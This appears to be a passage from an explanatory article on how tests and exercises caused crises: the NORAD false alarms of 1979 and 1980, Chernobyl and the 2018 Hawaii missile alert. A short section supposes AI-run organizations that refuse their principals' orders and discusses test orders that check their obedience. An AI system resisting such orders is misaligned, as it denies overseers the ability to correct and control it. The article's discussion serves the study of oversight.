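# Exercises and safety tests that triggered real crises, from Able Archer 83 to Chernobyl

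## How a test can cause the harm it is meant to prevent

Organizations that run dangerous systems test them and rehearse for emergencies. Armies simulate wars, power stations practise losing their electricity supply, and software companies deliberately break parts of their own services. Most of these tests and rehearsals pass without incident, but a few have caused the kind of emergency they were meant to prepare for, and others came close enough that historians still argue about them.

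On 9 November 1979 a practice attack of more than 200 submarine-launched missiles appeared on the live warning display of NORAD, the US and Canadian command that watches for incoming missiles. Odom, Brzezinski and Brown (1979) told President Carter in *NORAD False Alarm* that a test scenario had got into the display by mistake, and that officers had ruled out an attack in less than six minutes.

### Live tests, exercises, simulated data and abort conditions

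A live test is run on a system that is doing its real work or is still connected to that work. NORAD ran one on 6 June 1980 to find a fault that had put false missile counts on the screens of other command posts three days earlier. It ran its computers in the same configuration again, and the fault recurred. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980) reports that false warnings again reached the Strategic Air Command, which then ran the US bomber force, and that its crews went out to their aircraft and started the engines.

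In an exercise, people rehearse an emergency or a war that they would have to handle. A drill is a short exercise of one procedure, such as an evacuation. Official usage is looser. Among definitions collected by the German research organization Fraunhofer, one from the US Centers for Disease Control gives "drill" as another name for an exercise, while the US Defense Department uses "exercise" only for military manoeuvres and simulated wartime operations.

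Exercises also differ in how much real activity they involve. *Exercise Descriptions*, from the US emergency management agency FEMA, classes the tabletop exercise as discussion-based, in which people only talk through an imaginary emergency. In a functional exercise, managers make decisions in real time, but the movement of people and equipment is usually simulated. In a full-scale exercise, crews deploy and act as they would in a real incident. The military counterpart of the functional exercise is the command-post exercise, in which headquarters and communications staff act out a war with few or no troops in the field.

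Simulated data are invented readings or messages that testers feed to people or machines. In FEMA's functional exercises, a "simulation cell" supplies the data, and controllers use a list of scripted events to keep the players within agreed bounds.

An abort condition is a limit, fixed in advance, at which a test must stop. *Introduction to Chaos Engineering*, published by Gremlin, a company that sells tools for deliberately disrupting software, gives error rates and response times as examples. The limit is of little use unless somebody watches the relevant reading during the test and can stop the test before it causes damage.

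### Three ways a test does harm

People inside the organization can take simulated data for real. A warning officer's screen looks the same whether the numbers came from a satellite or a test file. If the officer then follows the procedure for an attack, aircraft and crews start to move. Test data can be mistaken for real data even under close supervision. A declassified document from the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University, describes a later NORAD test supervised by a general. An operator's mistake led to a switch being set wrongly at a satellite ground station in Australia, and the station transmitted test data as real. The test team spotted the error.

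Staff can also mistake a real attack for a false alarm. Hart and Goldwater asked in their report whether command-post staff who handled the false alerts of June 1980 well could have dealt with a real attack that arrived just after a burst of false data. They left the question open, and it applies to any test that gives staff a good reason to disbelieve their instruments.

Outsiders can mistake an exercise for a real operation. A foreign intelligence service may pick up troop movements and coded radio traffic without seeing the exercise plan that explains them. Announcing the exercise only partly solves this, because governments have lied about exercises before. Wikipedia's *Military exercise* cites the Warsaw Pact's invasion of Czechoslovakia and Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine as cases in which exercises disguised the build-up. The best-known case of possible misreading is Able Archer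 83, a NATO command-post exercise of November 1983. According to History News Network's *1983*, researchers at the National Security Archive believe the world came frighteningly close to nuclear war that year, but other historians dispute this.

Outsiders who mistake a test for a real attack are also harder to correct. In June 1980 the Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD to check a warning, and NORAD replied that it had no sign of any launch. A rival government would have no one to call, or little reason to believe the answer.

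The conditions of a test can make a system dangerous, even when everyone knows it is a test. Staff may have to put a plant into an unusual state or switch off equipment that would otherwise interfere with the test. O'Reilly's *Minimize Blast Radius*, a chapter written for software engineers, recounts that the 1986 test at Chernobyl concerned a backup source of power for the coolant pumps. The NRC, the American nuclear regulator, said the test lacked adequate planning, review and preparation.

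The NRC was also concerned about tests at American plants. Operators there must review their own tests for safety questions, and the NRC found that some of these reviews fell short. As a result, a plant could run a test without adequate safety provisions. It could also weaken a safety feature, and the problem might go unnoticed long after the test.

Unfamiliarity adds to the risk. Lochbaum (2016), in *Problems with "Infrequently Performed Tests" at Nuclear Plants*, points out that workers keep up their skill through daily or weekly repetition. When they rarely do a task, they may have forgotten the steps, or the steps may have changed since the last time. Many safety tests are rare by nature, so the people running them are often out of practice at the operation that takes the plant out of its normal state.

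### Why realism cuts both ways

A more realistic test reveals more, but people can more easily mistake it for a real crisis, and it can more easily become one. Planners cannot entirely remove this tension.

Software engineers make the case for realistic tests most openly. In "chaos engineering", they disrupt a system on purpose to see whether it copes. *Principles of Chaos Engineering* strongly prefers experiments on the live service with real customer traffic, on the grounds that systems behave differently in different environments and simulated traffic may miss what matters. It also acknowledges that such experiments can hurt customers, and tells engineers to minimize the "blast radius", the share of the live system that an experiment can reach. Gremlin likewise advises starting small and widening the experiment as confidence grows.

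Causing a little harm to prevent more makes sense when the harm can be kept small. O'Reilly's chapter argues that a good programme of experiments causes minor trouble for a few customers but prevents large outages. A video service, for example, can try a fault on a few of its viewers. A false warning of nuclear attack can't be limited in this way, and a reactor in a dangerous state endangers everyone downwind at once. The engineers' argument that only live conditions show how a system really behaves still holds for such systems, but their main safeguard, keeping the possible harm small, is much weaker.

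A planner can still choose which parts of a test are realistic. A test of whether a warning officer reaches for the right checklist needs data that look real to the officer, but the data can stay on that one console. If the planner only wants to check that a communication line works, the test message doesn't have to look like an attack.

According to Hart and Goldwater, NORAD checked its lines to the other command posts by sending a constant stream of filler messages. These had the same format as a real attack message, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In June 1980 a faulty circuit began replacing some of the zeros with twos at random, and the other command posts received false warnings of missiles. The attack-message format had added nothing to the check, and NORAD afterwards changed the filler to a message that reports only the state of the line.

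### What missile warning reports, and how fast

Several of the best-documented cases involve missile warning, and they make sense only with some idea of who sees what, and when.

Satellites detect a missile launch first, when their infrared sensors pick up the heat of the rocket motor almost as soon as it ignites. Ground radars later track the missile itself. The two rely on different physics, so a fault or natural effect that causes a false reading in one should not cause one in the other. The assessment that goes to the president draws on two independent kinds of source, a rule the Pentagon calls "dual phenomenology", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025).

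In 1980, by Hart and Goldwater's account, the information went to four command posts: NORAD in Colorado, the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon and an alternate centre in Maryland. The satellites and the radars that watched for submarine-launched missiles fed all four directly. The other sensors fed only NORAD, which analysed the data and passed on the results. For a submarine attack, the other three posts could therefore compare NORAD's picture with data straight from the sensors. Today's arrangement is similar. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) traces satellite data through ground stations to NORAD, the Pentagon centre and US Strategic Command in Omaha, which is now responsible for the country's nuclear forces.

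When the data looked odd in 1980, the command posts conferred by telephone at up to three levels. Duty officers handled the lowest, the missile display conference. In 1979 they held 1,544 routine ones and another 78 to examine possible threats to North America, because natural events in the atmosphere and on the ground can give off heat that resembles a launch. A threat assessment conference brought in more senior people, such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have brought in the president, but nobody had called one as of October 1980.

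There were four threat assessment conferences in 1979 and 1980. A falling rocket body caused one and the faulty circuit another. NORAD's own simulated data caused a third, in November 1979, and the other followed a Soviet training launch of four submarine missiles in March 1980, when one of the missiles appeared to be on an unusual course. Four cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they suggest that practice, whether a country's own or its rival's, was not an unusual source of serious alarms.

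The Congressional Research Service estimates that a missile from Russia would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and that one from a submarine close to the coast might take half that. After subtracting the time needed to detect and assess the attack and transmit orders, some analysts estimate the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. Knight-Boyle adds that word of a satellite detection could reach the president within minutes, while radars could identify long-range missiles about 10 minutes after launch, depending on where they came from. A president could therefore order a launch before radar has confirmed the satellite warning.

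Given those figures, six minutes was a long time in November 1979. The false display showed submarine missiles, and six minutes is two fifths of a fifteen-minute flight. However, some analysts cited by the Congressional Research Service think a president would be unlikely to read ambiguous data as an all-out attack. They note that he can always wait, since submarines at sea could survive to retaliate. The danger of a false alarm depends a good deal on whether they are right about how a president would behave, and no president has yet faced a situation that would show it.

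Realistic test data also remove some of the clues that help officers recognize a false alarm. In June 1980 the command posts dismissed the warning because the sensors had detected nothing, the missile counts followed no sensible pattern, and different posts were seeing different numbers. A well-made simulated attack does follow a sensible pattern, and if it reaches several posts at once, they will all show the same numbers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, describes the 1979 display as having the marks of a full Soviet attack and not looking like a local glitch. The sensors were then the best remaining check, and a test that also fed false readings into them would have removed it.

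### Testing whether an organization still obeys

Some tests check whether an organization follows orders rather than whether its equipment works. A principal is a person or body whose orders an organization is meant to follow, such as an army's government or a company's board of directors. A test order is an order that the principal gives mainly to see whether the organization carries it out, and can withdraw with little disruption. For example, a board might tell its company to halt a minor project, then let it resume a week later. An AI-run organization is a company, agency or force in which AI systems make most of the decisions and do most of the work. At present, AI systems do part of the work in many organizations.

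A principal has a reason to test whether an organization will change course on command. As long as orders match what the organization would have done anyway, one that would obey and one that would refuse behave the same way, so the principal can distinguish them only by giving an order that conflicts with the current course. In an organization of people, the principal can also learn of problems from employees who complain, resign or talk to journalists. An AI-run organization may have few people placed to notice that something is wrong, and if it runs on many copies of one AI system, the copies may share the same fault.

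A test order to halt work has to look real to be informative, so it carries the same dangers as any realistic test. Customers or rivals may act on it, and stopping the work may remove something that other people's safety depends on.

### The planner's choices

Whoever plans a realistic test of a dangerous system, or judges somebody else's plan, has to settle the following, roughly in this order:

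1. How to keep simulated data out of the systems that do the real work, as NORAD failed to do in 1979.
2. How to mark a drill so that everyone who receives it knows what it is, and how to call it off if they do not. The Hawaii missile alert of 2018 is the case here.
3. How to allow for outside observers, who mattered most in Able Archer 83. That case also raises the problem of deciding afterwards whether an exercise was a near miss, meaning an event that could have become a disaster and did not.
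4. What state the system should be in during the test, and at what point the test must stop. Chernobyl shows the cost of getting these wrong.
5. Whether the test is worth its danger at all. This comes late because the answer depends on how well the earlier precautions work.
6. What changes when the thing under test is an AI system that can itself act on the outside world, and how a principal could give a realistic test order to an AI-run organization.

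## Keeping simulated data out of live systems: the NORAD false alarm of 1979

In the late 1970s NORAD was replacing the computers in its command post under Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado. The upgrade, called 427M, had begun in 1968 and was due in 1976. *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), a report by the US Congress's auditor, the General Accounting Office (GAO), gives November 1981 as the new date. By then the system had 84 computers and more than 10 million software instructions. Eight contractors had worked on it under four Air Force contract offices, only one of them at NORAD. The Air Force and the Joint Chiefs had made NORAD use a standard military computer that was too small for the job.

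The new computers went into service before they were finished, so NORAD tested new software on the same computers it used to watch for missiles, although it knew this was a risk. After the false alarm, Senator Gary Hart asked why NORAD had allowed this, and officers told him they had recommended a separate, isolated computer for testing. The request had failed for "lack of funds", according to a NORAD message in the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012).

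### Eight minutes on 9 November 1979

The software being tested that day simulated a Soviet missile attack. Part of the simulation got into the live warning display, and the computers automatically passed the warning to command centres in the United States, Canada and Britain, as they would a real one. The screens at the Strategic Air Command (SAC) and the Pentagon showed the attack at the same moment as NORAD's.

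The file by Odom and colleagues includes Defense Secretary Harold Brown's detailed account to President Carter. NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. (A later National Security Archive headline gives 1,400 ballistic missiles, which fits Brown's figure if the scenario also included land-based missiles.) The NORAD staff could not immediately tell from the screen that the attack was false, so they began the alerting and checking procedures for a mass raid. At the Pentagon, the deputy director for operations called a threat assessment conference, one level below the conference that would have included the president.

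SAC and the Pentagon received some data straight from the sensors, and within a minute their officers had noticed details that a real mass attack could not have produced. NORAD's own staff began to see inconsistencies after about a minute. The warning satellites and radars were working normally, but the satellites had seen no launches and the radars had detected no submarine missiles.

According to the Air Force Historical Foundation, the test data ran on the operational side of the system for three minutes, and NORAD took eight minutes to assess that no attack was under way. Brown put it at less than six minutes from the first alert. The two figures may measure different things, since the officers on the conference call could have agreed that the threat was false before NORAD gave its formal assessment. The formal assessment mattered because, under a White House notification table published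 by the National Security Archive, a "medium" or "high" rating from NORAD would have moved the call directly to a missile attack conference.

By then NORAD had launched ten fighters, and the National Emergency Airborne Command Post, a converted Boeing 747 from which a president could direct a nuclear war, had taken off from Andrews Air Force Base without the president or the defense secretary. The aircraft took off even though officers had good reason within a minute to doubt the warning. Brown told Carter that the procedures for launching both kinds of aircraft needed review.

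### The story of the wrong tape

According to the National Security Archive, the simulated attack came from software that NORAD was testing on its computers, and it reached the warning display for reasons nobody could explain. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the live system by mistake. People still repeat this account, which the Archive calls a distortion. A tape may have had some part in it. The State Department told NATO allies that the system had mistakenly transmitted part of a test tape, and that no operator was at fault.

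NORAD set up a review board, like those that investigate aircraft accidents, and spent four months on tests and analysis. After the last test, on 14 February 1980, NORAD's commander reported to the Air Force chief of staff that the tests could not reproduce exactly how a machine called the Message Generator Recorder had failed (Hartinger, 1980). He left open whether the cause was human error, computer error or both.

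If someone had picked up the wrong tape, better labels and training would have done much to prevent a repeat. An unexplained fault is harder to guard against because a planner can't be sure that any particular fix deals with it. The safest response is to remove every path between the test and the live display. In November 1979, before the board had finished its work, Brown told Carter that NORAD had "eliminated" the possibility of a recurrence by banning anyone from connecting the test computer without first coordinating with and warning everyone concerned. The rule was sensible, but it could not rule out a fault whose cause nobody knew. In March 1980, Hartinger still listed a separate test facility among the work to be done.

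### June 1980: line checks that looked like an attack

A failing 46-cent chip, not a simulated attack, caused the false alarms of June 1980. It put twos in place of zeros in NORAD's line-check messages. A smaller version of the fault had appeared on 28 May, according to the NORAD chronology in the National Security Archive's *3/6 June False Indications*.

The chip was in the equipment that formatted NORAD's results as messages after the computers had finished their analysis, so NORAD's own screens stayed clear. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had no way of knowing what it was sending to the other command posts, and could therefore truthfully tell SAC that it had no sign of a launch.

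The first count appeared at SAC at about 2:26 a.m. Washington time on 3 June. It showed two submarine-launched missiles, then more eighteen seconds later. The SAC duty officer was under orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of attack, so he did, and the crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. When the display cleared, the crews shut the engines down but stayed on board. Then SAC's screen showed land-based missiles, and some time later the Pentagon's showed submarine-launched missiles.

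By this point all the command posts believed the data were false. The Pentagon duty officer called a threat assessment conference anyway, to end the incident and make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But the procedure for such a conference included getting another aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, ready for take-off. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and stayed up for several hours.

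Before NORAD reran its computers on 6 June 1980 to find the fault, it installed a software trap to catch the error, and SAC, NORAD and the Pentagon opened a continuous telephone conference. When the false messages came back that afternoon, the officers did not escalate to a threat assessment conference, according to that day's memo in the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980). NORAD did not switch to its standby computer until the end of the incident.

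Investigators settled on the chip as the cause, but in July Brown wrote to Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the suspected circuit fail again in tests. Carter put an exclamation mark beside the sentence.

### How often the warning system raised a question

Hart and Goldwater counted 2,159 routine missile display conferences at the command posts in the first half of 1980, already more than in all of 1979. They also counted 69 conferences to evaluate possible threats to North America. Together with the 78 from 1979, those 69 average about two possible threats a week over eighteen months. Officers resolved nearly all of them at the lowest level.

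GAO lists five threat assessment conferences and the senators list four, because GAO includes one on 6 June 1980. The White House memo written that afternoon supports the senators' figure, as does NORAD's chronology, which records only a missile display conference that day.

The counts cover only readings that began with a sensor. They exclude false messages from computers or communications equipment, which NORAD did not record before June 1980. NORAD's spokesmen thought such messages might occur two or three times a year. Brown therefore had no log of earlier computer errors to compare with the November alarm when he called it a freak incident.

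### Which alert actions belong to which alarm

Later accounts often confuse the November 1979 alarm with the one in June 1980, when bomber crews ran to their aircraft. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, says that nuclear bomber crews boarded their planes in November 1979 and that missile crews were on the highest alert. Kimball (2019), of the Arms Control Association, also says that bomber and missile forces were on full alert that day. Brown, however, told Carter that no nuclear-armed aircraft had been activated and that nobody had ordered a higher alert for any US nuclear force. Brown had an interest in reassuring the president, but he was writing in secret, within two weeks of the event, and Carter's national security adviser had already sent Carter a memo on it.

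The contemporary documents and the National Security Archive's reading of them give this picture:

| | 9 November 1979 | 3 June 1980 | 6 June 1980 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the false data | Simulated attack from software under test | Failed chip filling in line-check messages | The same chip, while NORAD tried to reproduce the fault |
| Highest conference | Threat assessment | Threat assessment | Missile display |
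| NORAD fighters | Ten took off | None took off | No launch recorded |
| National Emergency Airborne Command Post | Took off without the president | Taxied into position and stayed on the ground | Did not move |
| SAC bomber crews | No alert, according to Brown | Started engines | Some started engines |
| Pacific Command's airborne command post | No launch recorded | Took off | No launch recorded |

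The best-known story about the false alarm is hard to date. It appears in the memoirs of Robert Gates, a former White House aide who later became defense secretary, and he heard it from Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser. William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, woke Brzezinski with a call at three in the morning to say that about 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski told him to confirm that SAC was launching its planes. Odom called back to say there were 2,200 missiles. A minute before Brzezinski meant to call the president, Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had detected no missiles. Gates attributed the false alarm to exercise tapes that somebody had loaded by mistake.

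In 2012 the National Security Archive dated the call to 9 November 1979. Kimball dates it to 3 June 1980, and the evidence favours him. By NORAD's chronology, the June alarm began at 2:26 a.m. and lasted about half an hour, which fits the time of night and is long enough for three telephone calls. SAC was preparing its bombers during the June alarm but not the November one. The figure of 2,200 is what a chip that turned zeros into twos would produce, and NORAD recorded sudden jumps to counts such as 200 and 2,000. A later Archive headline quotes Odom on the Pentagon's conference call that night ("I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie"), so he was certainly following events.

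The exercise tapes and the figure of 250 don't fit the June alarm. An early press report, in NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979), places the November alarm in the "morning", which is too vague to exclude 3 a.m. Still, Gates was retelling another man's memory in a 1996 book. Most likely, the call came on 3 June 1980, and Brzezinski or Gates later attributed it to the better-known cause of the November alarm.

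Odom (1979), in *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning*, told Brzezinski that the Pentagon had put him into a threat assessment conference at 4 a.m. on 3 October. A West Coast radar had reported with high confidence that a submarine-launched missile would land off Oregon. He thought the rules required the duty officer to bring Brzezinski and Brown into a more urgent call, but the officer did not.

### Did the system correct itself?

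Brown's main point to Carter about the November false alarm was that the system corrects its errors before they build up into something dangerous. He admitted that several things had gone wrong and that the false alarm had put the procedures under severe stress. But officers had been able to check the display against separate warning paths, people had overridden the computers, and no nuclear forces had moved. Hart and Goldwater reached a similar view of June 1980, concluding that people had correctly judged the false information from the machines and that the United States had at no point been close to unleashing nuclear war.

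This is a fair description of what happened, but a good outcome under favourable conditions does not prove that the safeguards are sound. According to the National Security Archive (2019), Odom, then at the White House, argued in the autumn of 1979 against a new option in the war plan to launch land-based missiles on electronic warning of an attack, because the warning systems were "just not good enough". Relying more on early launch also leaves officers less time to find a mistake.

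Marshall Shulman, a senior State Department adviser on the Soviet Union, wrote of the November alarm that such false alerts were not rare and that he found the complacency about them disturbing. Brown sounded less confident after the alarms of May and June 1980. He told Carter that he considered the situation very serious and warned that an unrelated malfunction might someday cause another false alert, but he still maintained that the people in the system would prevent any irreversible step.

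The fullest criticism came from Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). As the National Security Archive summarizes it, Sagan argued that the same false alarms could have gone much worse if the Soviet Union had been testing missiles at the time or if relations had been in crisis. Officers might then have been jumpier and launched the bombers, or done something worse. He also thought the alarms were symptoms of deeper faults in the design of the command system, and that such accidents should be expected in any system so complex. Officials preferred to blame a cheap chip or a man with the wrong tape, which let them keep believing the system was foolproof.

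His book describes a precedent for his worry about coincidence. In October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, radar operators at Moorestown, New Jersey, reported that a missile had been launched from Cuba and would land near Tampa, Florida. They had been running a test tape that simulated a launch from Cuba when a satellite came over the horizon, and they confused the two. They worked out what had happened after the predicted time of impact passed without an explosion.

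Moorestown in 1962 had the same basic fault as NORAD in 1979, because people were watching for real missiles on equipment that was also showing simulated ones. But at Moorestown, a real object in the sky seemed to support the test data during a crisis, and the test scenario matched what everyone feared. In 1979 the sensors showed nothing, so people could tell that the attack was simulated. Brown's safeguard worked, but only because there was no real object in the sky that could be mistaken for a missile.

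The November alarm also caused a diplomatic dispute with the Soviet Union. Officials, perhaps hoping to calm people, had told reporters that the alert was not urgent enough to justify notifying the country's leaders. This alarmed Moscow. On 14 November the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the false alert was "fraught with a tremendous danger", and he seems to have been most worried by the reports that top leaders had not known about it. The Americans replied in December that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Soviet diplomats answered that their concern had been natural and that they had not meant to start a polemic. It isn't clear whether Soviet intelligence had detected the alert or Moscow only read about it in the newspapers. After the June alarms, reporters asked the Pentagon whether an American alert could set off a Soviet one, and then a further American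 one. An official could say only that he hoped the Soviet safeguards were as good as his own.

### What a planner can do

The surest precaution is to run tests on separate computers. NORAD eventually built an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs, with computers that did the same job as Cheyenne Mountain's but had no physical or electrical connection to them. It began operating on 29 September 1980 and cost $16 million. NORAD had earlier been refused a test site for lack of funds, yet the facility cost no more than a fifth of the 427M upgrade's overrun, which had by then reached at least $80 million. Slow purchasing rules were a weak excuse too, because once the test site became urgent, the Air Force got approvals in under two months that normally took 12 to 18 months. Hart and Goldwater blamed those rules for leaving NORAD with obsolete equipment, but GAO found no evidence that the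 rules had caused the false alarms.

GAO expected the new site to prevent any repeat of November 1979, because NORAD would no longer test software on the live system. But the site can prevent errors only in tests that are moved there. In a later NORAD test, an Australian ground station sent out test data as real, so the error entered the system far from the computers in Colorado. Planners have to trace the data's whole route, from sensor to screen, and check at each point whether simulated data could get in.

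Some tests can't be moved to a separate system. In June 1980, NORAD was looking for a fault in a particular piece of live equipment, and a copy elsewhere might never have shown it. In such cases it is sensible to take the equipment out of service first. NORAD could have moved the real work to its standby computer and disconnected the suspect machine from the other command posts before trying to make it fail. Engineers could still have recorded the false messages.

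Test messages should also be impossible to mistake for real ones. NORAD's 1980 change to its line-check format is the clearest example. NORAD added other protections that apply to any warning system. New software compared each outgoing message with its source data. An alarm sounded in the command post whenever a real warning went out, and a new display showed NORAD what the other posts were receiving. A simulated attack has to look convincing to the officer being tested, but its data can still carry a mark that makes every live computer reject it.

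Brown's rule of giving notice before connection takes little effort, and it would have helped in 1979. An officer who knows that a test is running can ask the test team about a strange display before any aircraft take off. The notice has to reach everyone who might receive the data, which in NORAD's case included command centres in three countries. But notice also gives staff a reason to dismiss a real warning that arrives during the test, and it doesn't protect against accidental connections. It works best as a supplement to physical separation, but NORAD had to rely on it for most of 1980 while the test site was unfinished.

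Finally, at least one independent source of real data should stay outside the test, and the people who would act on a warning should be able to see it directly. In November 1979 the satellites and radars provided this data. In June 1980 SAC had direct data too, but its duty officer had orders to alert the bombers on any indication at all, so the crews moved before anyone compared the two sources. SAC then changed the orders so that its forces would wait until NORAD had medium or high confidence in a warning, or until SAC received direct data from the satellites, or from the submarine-warning radars if the satellites were down. Waiting is risky because bombers on the ground have only minutes to escape a real attack, and Hart and Goldwater defended the early engine starts for that reason. Before the test, a planner has to decide how much of that time the staff can use for checking and which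 actions they may take meanwhile.

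## Marking a drill as a drill and calling it off: the Hawaii missile alert of 2018

On 13 January 2018, a duty officer in Hawaii believed a simulated message was real and warned the whole state of a missile attack. Unlike the simulated data that appeared on the wrong screens at NORAD in 1979, the message had reached only the duty officers who were supposed to hear it. The state took 38 minutes to send a correction over the same channels it had used for the warning.

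In April 2017, Hawaii began preparing for a North Korean missile. If one was on its way, US Pacific Command, the regional military headquarters, would telephone the Hawaii Emergency Management Agency, whose duty officers would warn the public by siren, mobile phone, radio and television. After the false alert, the governor asked a brigadier general in the state's defence department to review these arrangements. The resulting report, *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report* (Hara, 2018), found that the agency had started its drills before finishing its plan, and that the plan had no procedure for withdrawing a false alert. An unauthorized test on Guam, which North Korea had also threatened, had already shown the danger in August 2017, when it put a civil danger warning on two radio stations for 15 minutes.

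### How the drill became an alert

In the agency's drill, a supervisor telephoned the officers on duty and pretended to be Pacific Command. The officers then worked through the first seven steps of a 20-step checklist. *False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018), the state's own inquiry, found that they only simulated most of these steps, such as sounding the sirens and shutting the building's steel doors. But they used the real alert software to send a test message. Its drop-down menu offered both "Test missile alert" and "Missile alert", so an officer had to choose the right option in each drill to avoid alarming the state.

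Officers had completed the drill 26 times. In *False Emergency Alert in Hawaii*, Wiley (2018) gave the first detailed account of what went wrong, on behalf of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US broadcasting and telephones. The midnight shift ran the drill without trouble early on 13 January. Its supervisor then decided to repeat it at the 8 a.m. handover, without telling the incoming officers, to give them practice at a difficult moment.

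McGinnis (2018) told a Senate committee in *Hawaii False Missile Alert* that the outgoing supervisor mentioned the drill to the incoming day supervisor only minutes beforehand and not in writing. The day supervisor thought the drill was for the outgoing shift and so was not in the watch centre when it began.

At 8:05 the midnight-shift supervisor played a recording over the telephone. It began and ended with "exercise, exercise, exercise", but the middle used the wording of the public alert for a real attack, including "this is not a drill". Three day-shift officers listened on a speakerphone. The one at the alert terminal later wrote that he had heard "this is not a drill" but not "exercise". At 8:07 he chose the real alert. The software displayed the same confirmation prompt it used for a test, and he clicked yes.

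Wiley said the recording departed from the agency's script for drills. But Oliveira recommended removing "this is not a drill" from the checklist's wording for drills, which suggests that the written procedure was partly to blame. According to NPSTC's *FCC Releases Final Report on False Hawaii Missile Alert* (2018), the FCC later advised agencies to limit which employees can write or change a drill message.

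### A slip or a mistaken belief

On the day of the alert, the governor said that an employee had "pushed the wrong button", according to Fortune's *Hawaii Missile Alert Was Caused by Human Error, Officials Say* (2018). If the employee knew it was a drill and clicked on the wrong line, clearer software would probably have prevented the alert. But an employee who believes a missile is coming will choose the real alert and confirm it, however clear the menu and the confirmation prompt are.

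The evidence favours a mistaken belief, though it isn't conclusive. The officer refused to speak to the FCC, so its investigators had only his written statement. Wiley noted that the officer had correctly remembered the words "this is not a drill". Colleagues told Oliveira that the officer had confused drills with real events at least twice before. But in Oliveira's timeline, the officer waited for a colleague to announce the simulated siren before he sent the alert, which is odd for someone who thought the attack was real. The FCC accepted his account in its final report, which said he "believed that the missile threat was real", as quoted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *FCC's final report on false missile alert cites human error*.

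A second person's approval would have guarded against both kinds of error. McGinnis pointed out that only one officer had misunderstood, so requiring a second officer's approval would have stopped the alert. Hara found that not every shift required two people to send a missile alert, and that the software could not enforce such a rule.

The rule works only if the second officer judges the message independently, because two officers who had both missed the word "exercise" would still have approved the alert. The second check also takes time, but probably only seconds, and the checklist allowed five minutes for the alert and the other early steps.

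### Why the correction took 38 minutes

The agency knew of its mistake almost at once. At 8:08 the alert sounded on the phone of the officer who had sent it, and at 8:09 the agency's director told the governor it was false. At about the same time, a supervisor told the counties over a dedicated line that there was no missile.

At 8:12 the agency used the software's cancel function. A colleague had to take over the mouse because the officer at the terminal did nothing. The function signaled broadcasters and phone networks to stop repeating the alert, but it couldn't remove the alert from phones that already had it, and it didn't send an all-clear.

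For the next 15 minutes, staff telephoned counties and broadcasters while calls from the public jammed the agency's lines and web traffic crashed its site. The checklist had no step for telling the agency's press officer. At 8:20 the agency announced on Facebook and Twitter that there was no threat. The governor, who did not know his Twitter password, passed this on at 8:24.

Staff did not meet until 8:27 to discuss sending a correction through the alert systems. They had no message ready, and nobody had settled in advance which event code, the label for the type of emergency, to use for a false alarm. They picked "Civil Emergency Message" but thought they had to consult FEMA, which runs the gateway that passes alerts to phones and broadcasters. They reached FEMA on the second attempt, and FEMA agreed within 45 seconds. At 8:31 a manager logged in and began writing the correction, which went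 out at 8:45.

The agency had the authority to send the correction without asking FEMA. By Oliveira's timeline, trying to consult FEMA took at most about five minutes. Staff spent about 15 minutes on other things before they met to discuss the correction, and writing and sending it took 14. The lack of a prepared message therefore caused more delay than the mistake about FEMA. Hara also found a widespread belief that speaking to the public was mainly a job for the governor and other elected officials, although state law gave it to the agency's watch centre.

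The drills had not exposed the problem because they stopped at step seven of the checklist, before the steps for standing down. The agency's planning staff had noticed that it needed an all-clear message. Oliveira judged that preparing one during the previous two months would have prevented the delay. The FCC's *Report and Recommendations on Hawaii Emergency Management Agency January 13, 2018* concluded that reasonable safeguards would have prevented both the alert and the delay.

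### What the public did and suffered

McGinnis told the Senate that the alert caused "widespread panic". *Death was not in the agenda for the day* (DeYoung, Sutton and colleagues, 2019) surveyed people who lived through it, using volunteers recruited through social media and email, and found more mixed reactions. Respondents described looking for more information and watching how other people reacted. Some accounts were fatalistic, and some described lasting symptoms of traumatic stress.

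Hawaiʻi Public Radio reported that 16% of those surveyed said they had seen and shared a tweet by Tulsi Gabbard, then a member of Congress for Hawaii, about the false alarm. That figure can't be applied to the whole state, because the respondents were volunteers found through social media and probably used it more than most people in Hawaii. Respondents were more likely to trust a future tsunami warning than a future missile warning, according to the University of Georgia's *Don't panic*.

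Two other studies used tweets. Murthy, Krishna and colleagues (2019), in *Public Health Emergency Risk Communication and Social Media Reactions*, searched for keywords such as "ballistic" and "shelter" and compared 5,880 tweets from the 38 minutes before the correction with 8,650 from the 38 minutes after it. At first people passed on the alert, asked whether it was real and expressed fear. After the correction they also blamed the authorities, complained that they had not known how to take shelter, and asked how they could trust the next warning. The study does not measure how common each reaction was. Because it searched by keyword, some of the writers may not have been in Hawaii.

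Nickolas Jones and Roxane Cohen Silver tracked anxiety in the same people by the words they used in more than a million tweets. According to The Psychologist, the sample was almost 15,000 users who followed Hawaiian organizations, and the tweets ran from six weeks before the alert to three weeks after it. Anxiety seemed to stay high for days, especially among people who had seemed the least anxious beforehand.

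This is better evidence of lasting harm than a single survey because it compares people with their own earlier tweets, although word counts are a crude measure of anxiety. The finding about the calmest users is weaker because people with unusually low anxiety scores in one period tend to score nearer the average in the next, so some of the rise might have happened without any alert.

### The opposite error: taking a real attack for an exercise

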